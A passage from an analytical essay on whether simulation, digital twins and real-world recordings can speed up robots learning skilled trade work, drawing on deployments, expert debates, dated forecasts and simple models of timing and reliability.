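Real recordings can also improve simulation, because engineers use them to build and correct digital twins. Footage of a slipping wrench, for example, might help set the friction in a simulated joint. HUMXN's data could therefore be used to improve simulators as well as to train robot policies.

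The low share of simulation in the published mixtures is harder to explain as insurance. Simulated hours cost little to produce, and a company that expected them to teach as much as real ones would fill its training set with them. The table may still understate what simulation contributes, because it covers general training data and leaves out simulation used for walking, testing and later practice by trial and error. For work with the hands, most of these developers seem to treat simulation as a supplement for now.

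This doesn't establish what the trades will need, because these companies mainly want robots for warehouses, factories and housework, where real recordings are relatively easy to get. Simulation could be more useful than its share of these training sets suggests for jobs where recordings are hard to get, such as work in flooded cellars or on live wiring.

### Robots at work

Most industrial robots still follow programs that experts write for each task. Engineers can program a welding robot on a car line because the car body always arrives in the same place. Learned policies are useful where the material or its position varies, and a few are now in commercial use.

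In Utah, an autonomous wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial site with nobody in the cab. The company Actor operates it with a model from Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine shared by its partners' projects, in which developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the machine, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

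Of these robots, the loader's work is closest to a construction trade. It is unclear from the announcement whether someone supervises it from outside. Mistakes also matter less in loading than in plumbing, because a half-full scoop usually wastes only a few seconds.

| Job | How developers prepared the robot | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a dump truck in Utah | Real demonstrations on top of a general model | Nobody sits in the machine |
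| Packing customers' orders in a warehouse | A general model, in live use | Step in for the 3.6% of a full shift that the robot can't handle |
| Smoothing the edges of metal or plastic spacers | Four days of improving a general model with real data | Collect the data and choose what to fix |
| Servicing robot vacuums | Recordings of people and about an hour of robot data | Nothing during more than 200 repetitions in a demonstration |
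| Moving goods in a Siemens electronics factory | Training in simulation first | Run it as a trial |
| Inspecting oil, chemical and power plants | Engineers plan the route in a digital twin | Choose what to inspect and from which angle |

The second row comes from Physical Intelligence, whose model packed orders for the company Ultra with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure measures time, people did the work for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A similar rate would be less useful in home repair, because someone would have to be on hand for those minutes, and a plumber who was already there could do the whole job.

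The third row describes a finishing task, which has something in common with trade work. The start-up Almond used its robot to remove burrs, the rough edges left by manufacturing, from spacers that go into the robot itself. The skill took only four days to develop, but Physical Intelligence gives no success rate, and the parts are probably almost identical.

Two other projects are at an earlier stage. In March, Skild announced that its model would go into production with Foxconn for high-precision assembly of NVIDIA's Blackwell computers. This would be an important test, because Skild relies heavily on simulation and assembly depends on contact. The announcement gave no results. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news list, reports that the company Asylon will test Agility's humanoid robot Digit in aircraft inspections at an American air base under an 18-month contract.

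Among these examples, the learned policies in paid use were trained mainly on real recordings. The robots that relied more on simulation are in trials or awaiting deployment. None of them repairs plumbing or wiring in homes.

### Working robots as a source of data

Once a robot does useful work, the customer effectively pays for its recordings. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise the Open X-Embodiment collection, told Davison that this will rapidly lower the cost of robot data. There is already some evidence that such recordings improve robots' performance. When Physical Intelligence added data from Weave to its pre-training, Weave's robots missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many interventions.

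Pathak calls the difficulty a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot needs data before it can do work that produces more data. The problem is particularly bad in home repair, where a robot can't just try again after flooding a kitchen. A warehouse robot can start earning while it is still unreliable, because it can retry after dropping a parcel and one person can watch several machines. HUMXN avoids the problem by recording plumbers instead of robots.

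Trade robots might also start with the parts of a job where mistakes matter less. A robot that carries pipes, holds a light or clears out a cabinet could record many hours in real buildings before anyone lets it tighten a nut. The recordings would show cramped rooms, dirt and old fittings but few examples of tightening, so that data would still have to come from elsewhere.

Most of Physical Intelligence's partners run the model on remote servers, and some had trouble with their network connections. Better training data wouldn't solve this problem for a robot in a cellar with no signal, which would need enough onboard computing power to run the model itself.

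### Twins for planning and set-up

Many factories already use digital twins for *virtual commissioning*, which doesn't require training a policy. Engineers test a machine's layout, program and safety in the twin before they install the machine.

Qiteng Robot in Chongqing makes robots that inspect equipment in places with explosive or poisonous substances. Its technicians used to take a robot to each plant, map the site, plan routes, set inspection points and adjust everything by trial and error. They now build a three-dimensional model of the plant, check the routes and camera angles in it, and send the finished task to the real robot. In Xinhua's *数字孪生工程技术人员* (2026), a profile of the new occupation of digital-twin technician, Jiang Lei, an engineer on the team, says this can cut on-site set-up from two or three weeks to two or three days.

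That saves about 12 to 18 days at each plant. The figure comes from the company that sells the robots and covers only time on site, not the hours spent building the twin. The claim is still plausible because the twin mainly has to get geometry right. Friction doesn't affect a camera's view of a pressure gauge, but it does affect tightening a nut, so we can't infer much from the result about learning that task.

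Siemens sells software for digital twins. Its vice-president for South America, Daniel Scuzzarello, told Exame that PepsiCo had raised output by 20% in its first project and cut capital spending by 10% to 15%. PepsiCo also used the twin to find up to 90% of potential problems before any building work. Comau and other manufacturers test assembly lines and robot programs in the same way.

Scuzzarello, who sells simulation software, nevertheless says there is no reliable way to ensure that a simulation will anticipate every situation on a real factory floor. Siemens aims to find more failures in the digital twin, then test the real machine within safety limits and use its failures to correct the twin. Siemens followed this order in its trial at the Erlangen factory. Developers first trained the humanoid HMND 01 Alpha in simulation, and Siemens connected it to the factory's control systems. The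 robot then moved goods alongside the existing production equipment.

Home repair would benefit much less from this kind of planning, because a plumber may visit a sink only once, while an inspection robot may follow the same route for years. SimFoundry takes about eight minutes per object, including corrections by hand, so copying a cabinet with ten objects in it would take about 80 minutes, twice as long as a 40-minute valve replacement. The planning would be more useful in a block of 200 flats with identical bathrooms, because one twin could serve 200 jobs, with small corrections for whatever each tenant has changed.

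Factories can also change the building to suit the robot. Scuzzarello lists reach, visibility, floors, charging points and network coverage among the things a factory has to review before a humanoid can work there. A construction company could do some of this on a new building, where the walls are still open and the plans are up to date. In an old house, the robot would have to work with the building as it is.

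## What experts forecast, and how much faster data would help

Roboticists disagree about when robots will be able to do skilled work in old houses and how much sooner more data would make that possible. Much of the disagreement is about what robots lack now, whether that is variety in simulated training, real experience, a sense of touch, or paid work that would produce data.

### Krishna and Pathak: enough variety in simulation

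Ranjay Krishna of the MolmoBot project and Deepak Pathak, Skild AI's chief executive, expect variety in simulated training to close the sim-to-real gap. Krishna told Understanding AI that this is his team's bet. Pathak expects a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated worlds and robot bodies to adapt to the real world too. As with walking, that should work if the real world lies inside the simulated range and the policy can detect the conditions it faces.

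The strongest objection is that varying a simulation covers only the effects the simulator can represent. A simulated rigid pipe never twists, whatever its friction. Krishna's team hopes that better physics engines and learned world models will extend its method to contact-rich work and soft objects. The objection weakens each time engineers add a missing effect, and coding agents are speeding up that work. A good test would be whether a robot trained only in simulation can free seized nuts on old pipes. The insertion and cable experiments used clean parts, so they don't answer this question.

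### Levine: no substitute for real experience

Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, argued in the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers are substitutes for real-world data that limit what a robot can learn. Substitute data helps only where the same behaviour works in both the substitute and the real world. More powerful models are better at telling the two apart, so they are less likely to transfer what they learn from one to the other. Developers can remove the differences from the model's input, but this also removes information it could have used. On this view, substitutes can add to real data but not replace it.

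One reader replied that tennis players build most of their skill through drills before facing real opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models' ability to detect them, and asked for an experiment that raises the share of synthetic data to see whether performance drops.

In the co-training experiments, policies that could tell simulated images from real ones almost perfectly still benefited from the simulated data, and labelling the data as simulated or real made training work better. Detecting the difference therefore doesn't by itself prevent transfer, but these policies were small, and the effect Levine predicts could still appear in much larger models.

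Levine is sceptical of substitutes for real data, but in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, his median estimate for robots running households entirely on their own is 2030. He expects robots to improve from the experience they gather while working. In May 2026 he still argued for real data, in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. His company sells models trained on such data, so he has a stake in the argument.

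### Brooks: touch is missing from the data

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks objects to what the recordings contain. Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and founded several robot companies, argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to capture sound, pictures and text, shaped by how people hear, see and read. He says nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

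Brooks also argues that skilled hands depend on touch. In a demonstration he describes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. He says most robot policies turn current sensor readings directly into movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

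Readers objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that manual jobs require very different dexterity from hers, and that nobody without touch could pick the right object out of a pocket they can't see into. Another reader proposed using other sensors instead. Brooks didn't dispute that, and said he was criticizing the plan to learn from ordinary camera footage alone.

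His argument therefore weakens the case for simulation less than the case for video. A physics engine computes contact forces at every step, so it can supply a touch signal that a camera can't, although the signal may be inaccurate. The policies that inserted tight-fitting parts and sliced fruit used force or touch in this way.

Some later results also count against Brooks's timing. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. A Physical Intelligence robot has turned a key in a lock, which is hard without force sensing. But it was about five times slower than a person, and the company's robots averaged about 52% on the set of tasks that included the key. Ten years now looks too long for a fixed factory station,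 but Brooks may still be right about the trades, where the hand often works out of sight.

### Goldberg: robots that earn their data

Ken Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that investors will wait long enough. He recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering. In conventional engineering, separate modules handle jobs such as planning a path or controlling a motor, and engineers can test and repair each one. The aim is to build a robot reliable enough to sell, then use recordings of its work to teach it related skills.

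Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. At that rate of 5.5 years of data per year, reaching his 100,000-year target would take about 18,000 years. If the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about 14 years. Growth in the number of working robots therefore matters far more than the current size of the gap.

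The weakness of this plan is that handling parcels would teach a robot little about fitting pipes. Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them, but many skills lie between stacking boxes and sealing a compression fitting, and a robot would have to earn money at each stage. Cheaper equipment may let laboratories collect varied data before any robot is profitable. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* points out that a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, roughly the price of one research arm a few years earlier. The post concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually", which is close to Goldberg's position.

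### Two debates among roboticists

Goldberg moderated a public debate on the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation" at the field's largest research conference, in Atlanta in May 2025. *Science Robotics* published the arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for the data side. Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking, including their gaze, muscle movements and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a robot that cores and slices apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming it to.

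Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", a failure that would be unacceptable in safety-critical work. Billard said that real data is scarce, simulation is limited and the tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg preferred combining models with data, because robots trained on raw data had struggled with rare cases that a physical model could anticipate. Wang, who attended, noted that most of the audience leaned towards "false".

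The trades give some support to both the case for models and the case for data. Threads, levers and water pressure obey simple physics that can be modelled, but nobody has a model of what a previous owner did to the pipes, so data is more useful there. Digital twins use both models and data.

A later debate, at a conference in China, was about whether humanoid robots will soon replace most human workers. *Science Robotics* published it in May 2026 as *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). According to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the motion set a deadline of 2050 and the audience was about 3,000 people. About 80% voted against the motion before the debate and 90% afterwards.

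This vote is weaker evidence about the trades than it looks. Goldberg attributes the shift to Andra Keay's argument that American unemployment stayed roughly constant through a century of new machines, which is a point about economics. Someone could also vote no but expect robots to do most plumbing by 2050, because plumbers are a small part of the workforce and the robots don't have to be humanoid.

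Goldberg told Nautilus that carpenters, plumbers and electricians will be needed "for a very long time". His examples of what robots cannot do are becoming outdated faster than that conclusion. He said robots couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables, but Rivière and Denain had already described a Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes, about four times slower than a person. Tedrake's robot was slicing apples in 2025.

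### Dated forecasts

The most informative forecasts come from groups. Metaculus (2024), a site that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is a prediction market whose price reflects what traders will stake on this happening before 2030. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports a survey of AI experts on 17 domestic tasks.

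Brooks published personal forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* and, in summer 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. The consultancy McKinsey gives its view of building sites in *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*.

| What is forecast | Forecast | Who, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Robots able to do 39% of domestic tasks | By 2033 | AI experts, 2023 (The Star) |
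| Robots running households on their own | 2030 (median) | Levine, September 2025 |
| Humanoids working as surgeons or butlers | Not within ten years | Goldberg, September 2025 (The Robot Report) |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032, range April 2029 to June 2038 | 53 forecasters on Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | 49% | Prediction market, December 2025 |
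| General-purpose robot that learns from video, for under $20,000, before 2030 | 74%, up from 45% in October 2025 | 112 forecasters on Metaculus, July 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Brooks, first made in 2018 |
| Robot hands in use still far worse than human ones | Beyond 2036 | Brooks, January 2026 |
| Large-scale use of humanoids in construction | Perhaps a decade away | McKinsey |

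The rise from 45% to 74% in nine months may reflect prices more than skill. One reason listed on the Metaculus page is that many robots already cost less than $20,000.

None of these forecasts covers plumbing, wiring or repair. The closest is for a general household robot, and trade work is probably harder. Rivière and Denain rate laundry folding and tidying as the household tasks nearest to real use. They put furniture assembly at an early research stage because, in the best demonstration, a robot positioned the planks while a person screwed them together. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case, a task much like working under a sink. A household robot in 2032 would therefore suggest a later date for general repair work, though not necessarily for every trade task.

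The individual forecasters also have commercial interests. Levine's company needs investors who believe in general-purpose robots. Goldberg's company sells engineered robots. Brooks makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to venture capitalists why he isn't building humanoids.

### How much time faster data could save

A simple model shows how much depends on the role of data. Let T be the time until robots can do some job commercially, and s the share of that time spent waiting for data. If simulation makes the data arrive k times faster, the remaining time is

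T × (1 − s + s/k)

Nobody has measured s for any trade, so the three cases below are illustrations. Each starts from a T of ten years. The values of k come from the earlier example of a trade that needs 100,000 recorded hours. In that example, k is 10 if simulation replaces nine-tenths of the hours, and about 1.8 if it replaces nine-tenths of only the half that involves no forceful contact.

| Illustration | s | k | Remaining time | Remaining time if data were instant |
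|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying materials, where data is the main obstacle | 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Tightening fittings, where data is half the delay | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 years | 5.0 years |
| Gas work in occupied homes, where hardware and approval dominate | 0.2 | 10 | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |

Simulation saves more than seven years on carrying, and perfecting it would save less than one more. Better contact physics would help more with tightening, where raising k from 1.8 to 10 would cut the remaining time from 7.8 to 5.5 years. Gas work would still need eight of its ten years even with unlimited free data.

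Krishna and Pathak think that gathering data accounts for a large share of the delay and that simulation can greatly speed it up. Levine agrees about the share but expects robots at work to provide the speed-up. Goldberg also thinks data is the main obstacle, and would use engineering to put robots to work sooner. Brooks thinks more data of the current kind would do little for dexterity, because that data lacks touch and robots' hands are inadequate.

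The formula assumes that the other work starts only after the data is collected, but some of it can happen at the same time. Suppose collecting the data takes eight years, developing robot hands and getting approval together take six, and both start now. The job is ready to automate after eight years. Collecting the data ten times faster shortens that only to six years, because the hands and approval still take that long.

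Progress in one area can also speed up another. A convincing robot control policy would attract funding for better robot hands, and the first robots sold would collect real-world data. Both effects would make simulation more valuable than the formula implies.

### Reliability over a whole job

A repair succeeds only if every necessary step does. Suppose replacing a valve takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is

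0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To finish 95% of jobs, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, because 0.95<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.997. The failure rate per step would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26%, a factor of nearly 20.

Reducing failures with more data alone may take a very large amount of it. In the block-pushing experiment, prediction error fell as a power law of the amount of data. If failures fell at the same rate, which nobody has shown, cutting them by a factor of nearly 20 would take about 160 times as much real data or more than 30,000 times as much simulated data.

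Noticing mistakes helps much more. If each try has a 95% chance of success and the robot detects every failed step and retries it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole 20-step job about 95% of the time. If the robot detects only 80% of its failures, the job succeeds about 79% of the time. If it detects every failure but can't retry four of the steps, such as cutting a pipe or gluing a joint, the job succeeds about 78% of the time.

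Simulation is well suited to teaching robots to recover from failure, because a simulated robot can fail as often as necessary. Detecting failure is harder to teach, because a robot that can't sense a crossed thread has no signal to start again.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable and may reach 99.9%. A 20-step job would succeed about 82% of the time if each step were 99% reliable, and about 98% of the time at 99.9%. The 99% and 99.9% figures come from simple tasks in places designed around the robot. A humanoid robot made by Figure reached 95% when sorting packages in an hour-long demonstration.

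Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Speed matters more in home repair, where a 40-minute valve replacement would take between two hours and six hours 40 minutes at that pace, and the household would have no water in the meantime.

### What better data does not shorten

**Hands and arms.** Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, so two-fingered grippers are still standard. Software can make up for some of this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. But software can't supply force. If a seized nut needs 60 newton-metres and the wrench is 25 cm long, the robot has to push with 240 newtons, about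 the weight of 24 kg. Many light research arms can't do that, however well they are trained.

**Manufacturing.** Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the supply of precision gearboxes would currently cap production at about 500,000 a year. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

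American construction is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers. Even the current cap is comparable to that shortage, although warehouses and factories would compete for the same machines. Trade robots could also use ordinary robotic arms on wheels, and manufacturers already make about 570,000 arms a year. Production therefore seems unlikely to be the slowest step.

One speaker in the humanoid debate argued that a humanoid would cost more than a human worker, especially in China. The comparison depends largely on whether someone has to accompany the robot. A $60,000 robot that lasts five years costs $12,000 a year before repairs. If it works alone, that is far less than a tradesperson's wage. If it assists a plumber whose time is worth $50 an hour, it has to save 240 hours a year, about an hour per working day, to cover its price.

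**Safety approval.** Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because its motors can swing its legs violently when it falls. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, so small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to the danger of full-sized ones. OODA Loop's *2026 and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* reports that companies often keep Agility's humanoid Digit apart from human workers.

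A comment under Brooks's essay, apparently from someone at Agility, describes a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure in industrial settings. Making a robot safe in a kitchen with children will take longer. A wheeled robot would avoid most falls but couldn't climb stairs.

Many places require a licensed person to do or supervise electrical, gas and plumbing work, and an inspector may have to approve the result. These rules could delay the use of robots even after they become competent, or allow it early if a licensed plumber signs off on the work remotely.

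An insurer would also need to see about 3,000 jobs without a flood to be 95% confident that a robot floods fewer than one home in 1,000. A hundred robots each doing five jobs a day could finish those in six days. But a badly made joint may take years to leak, and no simulator can show in advance with certainty whether it will.

If contractors replace a tenth of their vans and tools each year, half of the old equipment is still in use after five years, even if every replacement is a robot. Brooks says that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 he first saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

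AI may shorten the research part of such histories, since agents already build simulators and write control software. Old buildings will change more slowly. A developer can design a new block with fittings that robots can easily reach, but most pipes are already behind walls.

### Which trade tasks would go first

Labour studies show why tasks are a better guide to automation than job titles. According to Nautilus, a 2013 Oxford report put nearly half of all jobs at risk, while a later estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was as low as 9%. The Oxford researchers rated whole occupations, whereas the lower estimate considered the tasks that individual workers do, and most jobs include some that are hard to automate. A plumber's day includes driving, talking to customers, finding faults, carrying, measuring and making joints, and robots won't learn all of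 these at once.

Current use suggests that measuring tasks will be automated first. In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), an industry survey, 45% of respondents used robots for layout, which means marking on floors and walls where things should go, and 35% used them to scan or document what had been built. No other use exceeded 6%. No respondent had yet made robots a standard part of operations, although 16% used them regularly across projects. Layout and scanning require almost no force, and a digital twin of the building supplies most of the information the robot needs.

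Rivière and Denain list demolition, bricklaying and surveying among the individual steps that specialised construction robots already perform. Carrying materials and holding parts in place could be automated next, because they depend mainly on skills that transfer well from simulation. Standardised connections in new buildings or workshops, such as snapping terminals onto rails, would probably follow. Repairs to old, hidden or damaged fittings are likely to be automated late, because the forces involved are uncertain and mistakes can't be undone.

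Employer surveys are too broad to test this order. HCAMag's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* cites a World Economic Forum report, based on more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies, which forecasts that robots and automation will remove 5 million more jobs than they create by 2030. That figure covers all kinds of work worldwide.

Automating the early tasks would mostly let each tradesperson do more. If fetching, carrying and marking out take up 20% of an electrician's time and a robot does all of it, eight electricians can do the work of ten. McKinsey likewise advises construction firms to plan for humanoids that support workers. Where skilled workers are scarce, the extra capacity might shorten waiting lists before it reduces employment.
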